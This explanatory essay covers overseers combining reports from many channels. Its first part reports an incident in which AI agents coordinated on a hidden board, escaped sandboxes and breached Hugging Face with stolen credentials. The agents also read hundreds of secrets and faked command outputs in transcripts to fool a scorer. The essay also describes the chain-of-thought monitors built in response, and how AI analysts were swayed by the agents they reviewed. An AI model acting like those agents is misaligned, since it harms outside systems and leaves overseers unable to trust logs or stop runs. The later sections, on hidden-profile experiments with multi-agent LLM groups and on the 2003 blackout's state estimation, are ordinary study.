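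The researchers worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To test how complete it was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimate that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

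Even with both sets of records side by side, the researchers misread a name. At first they took "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. They were specialists looking for connections, and they made the same mistake that an overseer makes with "orders-db" and "primary store".

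More worryingly, agents had altered some of the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained faked actions, in which the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found no case in which they expressed a wish to deceive people. All the faked actions METR found were small, obvious trials. Skilful fakes would be harder to spot, so the count is better evidence that agents could falsify a record than of how often they did.

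OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which seems to conflict with METR's finding. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI meant only that no agent changed a log after it was written. An agent can also make a command return a false result, which then goes into the log without any later edit. Storage that nobody can edit would protect against rewritten logs, but it would still keep the false results.

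Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because a day earlier they had gained wide control of the systems where it was stored. METR saw no successful deletions and thinks major changes are unlikely, but it can't rule them out.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers found that these analysts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, which METR asked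 to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

That second review shows why adding another reader doesn't always help. Both analysts ran on the same model, so they were likely to make the same kind of mistake, and some of the attackers also ran on that model. METR didn't catch the analysts lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are more trustworthy than the account of what the agents wanted, because they depend less on the analysts' judgement.

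### OpenAI's new monitoring and escalation rules

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

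For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Paging the teams together helps with unlinked warnings, since a researcher and a security specialist see the same alert at the same time. The pause rule addresses underestimation because responders no longer need a reason to stop a run, as they did on 27 June. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause that run, since the alarm was true and they had correctly found its cause.

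It is less certain that the rule would have applied that day. It covers likely violations of a "critical security boundary", and someone might not have counted scanning inside the research network as such a violation. In August, OpenAI was still developing its definitions of severity, but it intended to require escalation for unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the board itself.

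The benefit is clearer for 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained control of one of the machines running Artifactory and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a protected store. A pause after 30 minutes would probably have prevented both.

OpenAI is also specifying which teams must join a response, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. The rule on restarts is directly relevant to the decision to resume testing on 7 July. But someone with clear authority to restart a run can still decide badly if nobody tells them what happened earlier. The plan also covers cases where employees notice bad behaviour themselves, as the team did in late May. This part may be the hardest to enforce because it depends on someone recognising that an odd observation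 is worth reporting.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to test this, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

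The monitor would plausibly have noticed something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it discovered the board, and others discussed whether attacking Hugging Face was allowed. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the version of the monitor used in the replay included those improvements, the test was easier than a new incident would be.

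The timing is also less impressive than it sounds. Agents first took confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If the thirty hours are counted back from then, the alert would have come on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. That was about a day after the agents began to coordinate on the new board, which started on the afternoon of 8 July, and more than six weeks after staff first saw a board. The claim is also only that the security team would have been paged, not that anyone would have decided to stop the run. In June, OpenAI's existing tools raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and the run continued.

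An incident on 20 September provides a better test, because OpenAI didn't know what was coming. A model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This time staff saw the warning and treated it as serious. But this is a single case that OpenAI itself reported, from a period when the whole company was alert to the danger. The model also escaped after two months of work on the restrictions it evaded.

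OpenAI has since added further measures. Its guidelines of 29 September recommend automatic pauses for affected runs and tamper-proof storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools. It also has its strongest models try to contact agents from which they should be isolated, which directly tests for new message boards. IT之家 adds that a central "Control Room" can stop a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have shortened the delay on 19 July but made no difference on 27 June, when nobody gave the order.

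These measures rely heavily on models that read the work of other models, and METR's experience with its AI analysts is a reason for caution. A monitor that checks whether an agent crossed a particular boundary may be less easily swayed than an analyst that must explain what happened, because its job is narrower. It still must not treat other agents' approval as permission. Monitoring may also get harder. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site, described OpenAI's proposal for common limits on how capable AI systems may become. OpenAI wants the test for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

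## Language-model groups in which each agent holds different facts

We can't know what OpenAI's leaders would have decided in July 2026 with the earlier warnings available to them. But in an experiment, researchers can control who knows which fact, let a group discuss, and compare its decision with that of someone who has all the facts. Psychologists have run such experiments with people since the 1980s, and researchers have more recently run them with groups of agents that use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

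### Hidden profiles

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the original experiment in 1985. In a simulated political caucus, each group member read descriptions of the candidates that left out some facts, which made the best candidate look worse than he was. Together the members had enough information to correct this, but the groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured before the discussion. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone knows favour one option and a better option emerges only when members pool the facts that each of them alone knows.

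Suppose three agents advise the overseer of the ordering service on whether to rent a server from company A or company B. All three know that A is cheaper and answers support calls faster. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that B has fewer outages, the second that B makes hourly backups, and the third that B's servers are closer to the shop's customers. Each agent therefore has two facts in favour of A and one in favour of B, and recommends A if it weighs every fact equally. Together, the five facts favour B by three to two, but an overseer who receives only the recommendations sees all three agents support A.

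Asking the agents how many facts they have on each side doesn't help unless the overseer also knows which facts they counted. Suppose three agents each report "two for A, one for B", which adds up to six against three. If they all hold the same two facts for A and each holds a different fact for B, the overseer has counted the two shared facts three times, and B is ahead by three to two. If they instead hold six different facts for A and the same single fact for B, A is ahead by six to one.

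Discussion does not reliably solve the problem, because facts known to every agent are more likely to come up than facts known to only one, even if no agent prefers familiar facts. Suppose each of the three agents has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. At least one agent will mention a given shared fact about 66% of the time, while a fact known to only one agent will come up 30% of the time. All three facts for B, each known to only one agent, will come up less than 3% of the time.

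In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of hidden-profile experiments with people. According to the summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups discussed shared facts substantially more than unshared ones and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. Each task has several options, of which exactly one is correct. Every agent receives the shared facts *S*, and agent *i* also receives its own facts *Uᵢ*, so it starts with *Iᵢ = S ∪ Uᵢ*. A task is a hidden profile if it meets two conditions:

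- No agent can work out the correct option from its own *Iᵢ*.
- The agents can work it out from all their facts together, *I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ … ∪ Iₙ*.

The paper's formula is looser than its wording, since it requires only that at least one agent choose wrongly before the discussion. In practice, the researchers used a screening test to select tasks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 200 candidates, and agents running on the same model tried them without discussion. A task passed if the agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. To the 57 tasks that passed, the researchers added three they had written and five from earlier studies of people.

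In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each also knows a different fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked that truck. The right answer is North Hill, because the driveway is still open. Unlike the facts about the servers, these mean little separately. For example, a leader who knows the river level but not about the dam might think the bridge is safe.

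Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, without telling the agents that their information differed.

| Who decided | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
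| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, the same three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

The human participants were 96 paid volunteers, who had 15 minutes to chat online in groups of four. They gained more from discussion than GPT-4.1 did, even though they did worse when given all the facts. But the comparison covers only three tasks and one model, and the researchers had told the models to keep each message to one or two sentences. Groups running on Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 88.9% in a later test, apparently on the same three tasks, so people don't always discuss better than models.

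Babu and colleagues also found a gap between discussion and full information, using a set of 15 models that partly differs from Li and colleagues' set. The models averaged 28.5% after discussion in fixed turns and 73.1% with all the facts. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, scored 43.1% after discussion and 95.4% with all the facts.

To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. Instructions alone helped less. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1's agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

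The researchers also tried adding a "secretary", an agent that summarised everything disclosed so far after each round. With a secretary, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to only 24.1% on the 18 tasks, though Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71.3%. A secretary can only organise facts that agents have already mentioned.

Agents in a discussion can sway each other and settle too early on a popular option. Agents that report through separate channels can't do this, but they also never hear the fact that makes their own fact important. For example, the leader who knows the river level doesn't find out about the dam. HiddenBench's forced-disclosure test comes closest to an overseer with complete reports, but each agent in it had only a handful of short, true facts to pass on, which is very different from the transcripts that METR had to read.

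An agent's stated answer may also differ from its best estimate. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) separates the two by asking each agent for a private answer, a public answer and a document to share with the group. An overseer who sees only the public answers can mistake withheld dissent for agreement.

### Asking for the missing facts

Li and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. With this procedure, three models scored between 73% and 80% on the 18 tasks.

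The improvement is hard to measure because the starting scores were oddly low. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on these 18 tasks without the procedure, but about 34% across the whole benchmark. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% and 55%, respectively. Either the tasks were unusually hard or the test differed in some other way.

Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues built, adapts its requests to the discussion. It works in a cycle:

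1. Each agent states how probable it thinks each option is.
2. The program scores the discussion on six points: the group's uncertainty, disagreement between agents, repetition, new evidence, length, and confidence that has little evidence behind it.
3. A controller chooses what to ask for. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute evidence after saying little so far.
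4. The program chooses who should answer. Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.
5. The agent's answer joins the discussion, and all the agents update their probabilities.

The best controller on average was a set of fixed rules. It reached 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for discussion in fixed turns. It also beat single agents that had all the facts by 13 percentage points, but those agents answered without any discussion, while the Consilience groups worked through the facts over several messages. On a second set of tasks, which were about group travel, the gain was smaller, with the best controller scoring 67% and fixed turns 50%.

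Babu and colleagues present a statistical guarantee as their main contribution. Before a request goes out, the program tries every possible request from the same point in the discussion and scores the results. If the controller's choice scores too far below the best one, the program replaces it. A technique called *conformal prediction* uses earlier discussions to set the permitted shortfall, so that a new choice stays within it with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The score measures how well the discussion seems to be going, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the final answer is correct. The step also seems to add little accuracy. On the same 12 models, the fixed rules averaged 82% without this step, though the two tests may not have used the same tasks.

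The requests themselves probably matter more. Removing the request aimed at quiet agents lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and removing the request for new facts lowered it by 3.8. Removing the request for challenges lowered it by 1.2, and removing the request to explain disagreements made no difference on average.

Some of the improvement may come from the instructions. Consilience tells each agent which information is "visible only to you" and asks it to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench mixes an agent's own facts with the shared ones without labeling them, so its agents don't know which facts the others lack. An overseer could copy Consilience by telling each agent what the others already know, but someone would have to keep track of that.

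### When conclusions are enough

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies a situation closer to the overseer's. In its experiments, agents hold separate evidence, and either a fixed rule or a final reader combines what they send. The results show that an overseer can sometimes do without the underlying facts.

In the server example, suppose A and B start out equally likely to be better, and each fact independently doubles the odds of the company it supports. Each agent has two facts for A and one for B, so its odds are 2 to 1 for A, or 67%. If the overseer multiplies the three reports together, the result is 8 to 1 for A, which counts the shared facts three times. The shared facts alone give odds of 4 to 1, so the overseer should divide by 4 twice to remove the extra copies. The result is 8/16, or 2 to 1 for B, exactly what all five facts imply. For *n* agents with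 odds *O₁* to *Oₙ*, and shared facts that give odds *C*, the rule is:

*O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / Cⁿ⁻¹*

An overseer who knows what the shared facts imply can therefore identify the right company from three probabilities, even when three recommendations would be misleading. Chu and Shen tested an equivalent rule on agents with independent sensor readings, and it recovered the exact probability in all 32 cases.

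The rule fails when facts matter only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it sees. The overseer learns nothing from these reports, but would know whether the connectors match if the agents reported the two facts instead.

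Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss* as the extra uncertainty that remains when agents report perfectly accurate probabilities instead of sharing all their evidence. In the connector example, the loss is one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In 60 more complicated checks of orders against products, the pooled probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while a model that read the underlying specifications was right every time. More accurate agents wouldn't close this gap, because the reports contained no errors. The same problem arises in the example of the village's river and dam.

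It can also help if the reader asks a question before the agent reports. In another test, one agent held a table of repair decisions and another knew which error code mattered. Messages were limited to 64 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The reader was right in 74 of 100 cases when the table's holder sent what fitted without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the holder received the code first. The advantage disappeared when a more compact format let the whole table fit.

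Sending everything wasn't always enough either. When the reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until the researchers allowed it more reasoning. The tasks were tidy and invented, and a program copied the chosen facts word for word, so the results don't measure the errors a model might introduce when it summarises in its own words.

A group can also reach a correct decision with a poor picture of the situation. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested groups on medical and disaster scenarios and scored both their answers and their reconstruction of the facts. Even when all the evidence was reliable, spreading it among agents lowered the reconstruction score by about 34%, but answer accuracy by only 7% to 12%. HiddenBench scores one decision per task, so it may understate how much of the picture a group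 loses. An overseer might notice the loss only when a later decision depends on a missing fact.

### Full records or condensed results

In June 2025, two AI companies gave developers apparently opposite advice on what agents should pass on. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Yan (2025) recommended having agents share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". In his example of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one makes the background and another makes the bird, but the styles clash because neither saw the other's choices. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting up a task to a game of telephone.

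Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator assigns several agents to research different parts of a question. Each agent reads a lot of material and returns only what seems most important. On Anthropic's own test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%.

That figure doesn't show that summaries are better than full records, because the system also used far more computing. Anthropic found that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many. On a related search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the gain may come mostly from reading more.

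The two companies also agreed on more than their advice suggests. Anthropic warned that its design suits tasks that agents can split into independent parts, and that most coding is a worse fit. Yan accepted that full records eventually become too long. He proposed using a model to compress an agent's history into its key details and decisions, though he called this "hard to get right".

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recommends that one agent make all the changes while others advise it, and describes a reviewer that works best when it doesn't share the coding agent's context. The reviewer has less to read and can question assumptions that the coding agent has accepted. This is consistent with the case for independent channels, but the reviewer only checks finished work, and the coding agent still has to judge its findings against what the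 user asked for.

Anthropic's later advice also depends on the task. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) favours delegating side tasks because every file an agent reads stays in its context, slowing the agent and raising costs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends an orchestrator for clearly separate subtasks and shared state when agents build on each other's findings.

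Some developers combine the two approaches. Each agent saves its full results in a common file store and sends the orchestrator a short summary with a reference to the file. This keeps the details available without making the orchestrator read them all, though it causes problems if several agents change the same file at once. It works only if the orchestrator knows when to open a file. In Chu and Shen's test with the error codes, the question identified the entry that mattered, but in the village, a summary reading "the bridge is open" gives the orchestrator no reason to look up the river level.

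The experiments suggest that a summary should include the facts behind a recommendation, especially those that count against it or that other agents may not know. They don't show how much detail a long task needs, and even complete records help only if some agent holds each necessary fact. The agent writing the summary may also not know which details matter, as with the agent that installed version 5. Yan's 2026 article still lists getting agents to share discoveries that should change the others' work as an open problem. Cognition found that models don't share such discoveries by default, and that orchestrators wrongly assume the agents they direct have the same information they do.

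## The 2003 North American blackout: checking reports against a model of the grid

Some reports describe quantities that must add up. If two power lines carry everything that leaves a substation, their readings should sum to the reading on the substation's total meter. An overseer can then notice a wrong reading without visiting the meters. In *state estimation*, a program applies this idea to a whole power grid by finding the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. On 14 August 2003, the state estimator that covered northern Ohio was not working for most of the afternoon. Meanwhile, a series of line failures there grew into a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

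The estimator belonged to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the overseer in this case. MISO was the *reliability coordinator* for 37 control areas, each a territory where one organisation balances supply and demand from minute to minute. FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio. American Electric Power (AEP), its neighbour to the south, had a different coordinator, PJM. The fullest account of the day is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on the companies' computer records and telephone transcripts.

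### Fitting a state to the readings

The state *x* is a set of numbers from which a model can predict every reading. For a grid, these are usually the voltages at its junctions. If the model predicts that meter *i* will read *hᵢ(x)*, and the meter actually reads *zᵢ*, the difference between them is the *residual*. The estimator chooses the state that minimises

*J(x) = Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²*

Here *σᵢ* is the meter's standard error, the typical size of its mistakes. Dividing by it gives more weight to more precise meters.

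In a simple example, a substation has two branches, and the state is just the flow on each branch. The branch meters read 60 and 25, the total meter reads 100, and each has a standard error of 2. Any two of these readings could be true together, but not all three, because 60 and 25 add up to 85. The best fit spreads the difference of 15 evenly across the three readings, with 65 and 30 on the branches and a total of 95. Each reading is then 5 away from its predicted value, and *J* = 3 × (5/2)² = 18.75.

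Ordinary meter errors also make *J* larger than zero, so the overseer needs to know how large it normally gets. If the model is right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, *J* follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Here that is three minus two, or one. *J* would then exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 18.75 is strong evidence of something beyond ordinary meter error.

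The overseer can't tell where the error is, though. Raising either branch reading by 15 would make the three readings agree, and so would lowering the total by 15. All three residuals are the same size, so the overseer can't use them to choose between these explanations.

Now suppose that the second branch has another meter, which reads 39. The best fit changes to 63.2 on the first branch and 33.6 on the second:

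| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Normalised residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 60 | 63.2 | −3.2 | 2.53 |
| Second branch, original meter | 25 | 33.6 | −8.6 | 5.55 |
| Second branch, added meter | 39 | 33.6 | 5.4 | 3.49 |
| Total | 100 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 2.53 |

*J* is now 30.9, above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. To find the meter most likely to be faulty, the program calculates each reading's *normalised residual*, which is the residual divided by the standard error it would have if every meter worked normally. This adjustment matters because the best fit moves towards every reading, and it moves further towards readings that the other readings constrain less.

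The meter that reads 25 has the largest normalised residual. If the overseer discards that reading, the other three fit almost perfectly, and *J* falls to 0.08. The added meter also had a large residual, but only because the bad reading had pulled the estimate down. Removing one suspect reading at a time and refitting is therefore safer than discarding every reading that looks wrong.

With the original three meters, *J* reaches the 5% threshold of 3.84 only when the branches and the total disagree by about 6.8, so smaller errors pass undetected. That threshold would still produce about 14 false alarms a day if the estimator ran every five minutes, as MISO's normally did. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let larger errors through.

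### Errors that the test misses or misplaces

The test needs more readings than unknowns. With only the two branch meters, any pair of readings fits perfectly, so *J* is always zero. Even on a grid with thousands of meters, some readings may have nothing to check them against. Engineers call these *critical measurements*. *State Estimator Observability and Redundancy Requirements* (2004), a proposal by staff at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, covers them.

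An extra reading helps only if it can go wrong independently. Suppose a computer calculates the substation's total by adding the two branch readings. If the second branch really carries 40 but its meter reads 25, the computer reports a total of 85. All three numbers agree and *J* is zero, although two of them are wrong by 15. Accurate meters would show the same readings if the second branch carried 25, so no calculation based on the readings alone can reveal the error. The same is true of any combination of errors that produces readings consistent with another possible state of the grid.

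Shared errors can also lead the overseer to suspect the wrong meter. Suppose there is again a separate meter for the total, and both meters on the second branch read 25 when the true flow is 40. If the first branch reads 60 and the total reads 100, *J* is 22.5, so the test detects a problem. But the largest normalised residuals, 4.74 each, belong to the first-branch and total meters, which are both correct. The two faulty meters agree with each other, so their normalised residuals are only 1.94.

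Alternatively, all four readings may be correct, and the missing 15 may be flowing through a third line that the model lists as switched off. In that case, the overseer should correct the model and keep every reading. According to PSERC (2002), a report from an American research centre on power systems, real estimators could find most kinds of error in meter readings but remained vulnerable when a switch or circuit breaker was not in its assumed position. MISO had this problem twice on the day of the blackout, though in both cases its model listed a failed line as working.

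### How MISO lost its picture

MISO used the estimated state for *contingency analysis*, which simulates the loss of individual lines and power stations and lists the overloads that would follow. Industry rules required the grid to be able to survive the loss of any single element. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to prepare the grid for another.

| Time | On the grid | At MISO | At FirstEnergy |
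|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | A line belonging to Cinergy, another utility, is out of service | The estimator's solution fits the readings badly | – |
| 13:00 | – | An analyst corrects the line's status and gets a good solution, but leaves the automatic runs off | – |
| 14:02 | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio fails | The model still lists it as working | – |
| 14:14 | – | – | The last valid alarm arrives |
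| 14:40 | – | Staff switch the automatic runs back on, but the estimator can't find a solution | – |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line fails | Breaker signals arrive, but nobody connects them with the line | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails | An overload alarm leads staff to call FirstEnergy at 15:36 | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line fails | Contingency analysis works again, run by hand | An operator reports the computer trouble a minute later |
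| 16:04 | – | Both tools are fully back in automatic operation | – |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line fails and the cascade begins | – | – |

The first failure was a missing link between two channels. Control areas sent MISO the status of their lines over a data network, and MISO's computers were supposed to pass it to the estimator. For this to work, everyone had to use the same names for the data and MISO had to set up a connection for each line, which nobody had yet done for the Cinergy line. The estimator detected the mismatch as it should have, and an analyst took about 45 minutes to find the cause and correct the model.

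To work on the problem, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch, thinking the repair was complete. The 13:00 solution was correct when he saw it, but the estimator did not update it as the grid changed, and nobody noticed for more than an hour and a half.

When staff restarted the automatic runs, the estimator failed because of the Stuart-Atlanta line. The line was in PJM's territory but affected flows in MISO's, and its status also wasn't linked automatically to the estimator. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that the line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer then spent about 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work with the line included. MISO called PJM at about 15:30 and learned that the line had been out since 14:02.

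MISO had also checked a shared database of equipment outages and found nothing about Stuart-Atlanta, because the line's owner had not promptly reported the failure. No rule set a deadline for reports, and some companies updated their entries only once a day. A missing entry could therefore mean either that a line was working or that nobody had reported its failure yet, much like the empty patch on the AWACS screens in 1994.

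The loss of Stuart-Atlanta disabled the estimator that MISO would have used to watch FirstEnergy's grid, though it had no significant electrical effect on the grid itself. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counts the estimator and the contingency analysis as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, despite the brief success at 13:00. Its interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, gave a shorter period, from 12:37 to 15:34.

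MISO had other sources of information, but its operators still missed the failure of the Harding-Chamberlin line. Their screens showed which circuit breakers had opened, but operators had to look up which line the breakers belonged to. Nobody at MISO realised that the line had failed until staff reviewed the breaker log that evening. A separate tool for monitoring important groups of lines also continued to treat Harding-Chamberlin as working.

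At least six MISO officials were also working on a different emergency on Cinergy's network that afternoon, according to a New York Times article reproduced on the GENI website. The estimator's failure left them less sure what to do there too.

### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn when equipment failed or approached a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event. The system had no alarm for its own failure, so the screens looked the same as they would with no new alarms to report.

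When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about both failures but didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every program running, although the alarm program was still frozen. The staff took the diagnostics as proof that the system worked and didn't ask the operators whether they were receiving alarms.

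The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP. An operator could have found the failed lines by opening the right screens, though the screens became very slow at times. But the operators believed an alarm would sound if anything happened, so they had no reason to search.

Several people outside FirstEnergy's control room gave its operators reason to suspect a problem. AEP called at 14:32 about Star-South Canton, a line crossing the boundary between the two companies, which had failed at 14:27 and automatically reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator said his side had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment at the site, and the operator repeated that he had no alarms and saw no problem. An AEP technician verified the failure at the substation, but AEP dismissed the recorded evidence as a "fluke" and began checking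 its own protective equipment.

More than an hour and a half before the cascade, both companies therefore knew that their channels disagreed. But they put too much trust in FirstEnergy's lack of alarms, and AEP began to doubt a correct report. AEP's equipment had recorded a specific event at a specific time, which was better evidence than the absence of alarms at FirstEnergy.

After 15:30, operators at two power stations called to report strange readings, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania called to ask whether something had happened further west. At 15:36 MISO warned that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would cause an overload, not knowing that the line had failed four minutes earlier. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that the system had "something seriously sick".

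Wrong names and inconsistent figures made the last half hour harder. A tree-trimming crew saw a tree short-circuit the Hanna-Juniper line but reported it as the nearby Eastlake-Juniper line. The operator checked Eastlake-Juniper, saw power flowing on it and became more confused.

At 15:56 PJM called FirstEnergy to say that the Sammis-Star line was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this. FirstEnergy used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical load) for the line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have been above PJM's limit but below FirstEnergy's, even if both had read it from the same meter. FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was outside their own system, and one said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

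The operators also shared little information with each other. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. According to the Task Force, this lack of sharing was the most critical reason for the delay in putting the clues together.

### What a working estimator could have changed

The estimator's failure did no direct harm before the Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05. The Task Force modelled the grid just before then and found that it could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible losses. Once the line was out, losing the Hanna-Juniper line would have overloaded another major line. With a working contingency analysis, MISO could have seen this danger about 26 minutes before Hanna-Juniper failed.

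However, it would not have shown that Hanna-Juniper was about to fail. Harding-Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, Hanna-Juniper was carrying 88%, and Star-South Canton was at 93% of its emergency rating. All three touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. A line's rating assumes that the space beneath it is clear, which the meters can't check. Even if the estimator had described the flows accurately, MISO could still have overestimated how much the lines could safely carry.

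MISO would also have had to persuade FirstEnergy to act. The most reliable remedy was to deliberately cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand there before Sammis-Star failed would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy could have done this, but it had few switches it could operate remotely to cut off customers, and its operators didn't believe there was an emergency. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority over it, but the Task Force concludes that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

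Evidence from the rest of the afternoon suggests a valid analysis might not have been enough. MISO got one at 15:41, about 24 minutes before the cascade, and still gave FirstEnergy no such instruction. FirstEnergy had its own state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes, and contingency analysis, which was probably running too. Investigators found no sign that anyone consulted FirstEnergy's contingency analysis that afternoon.

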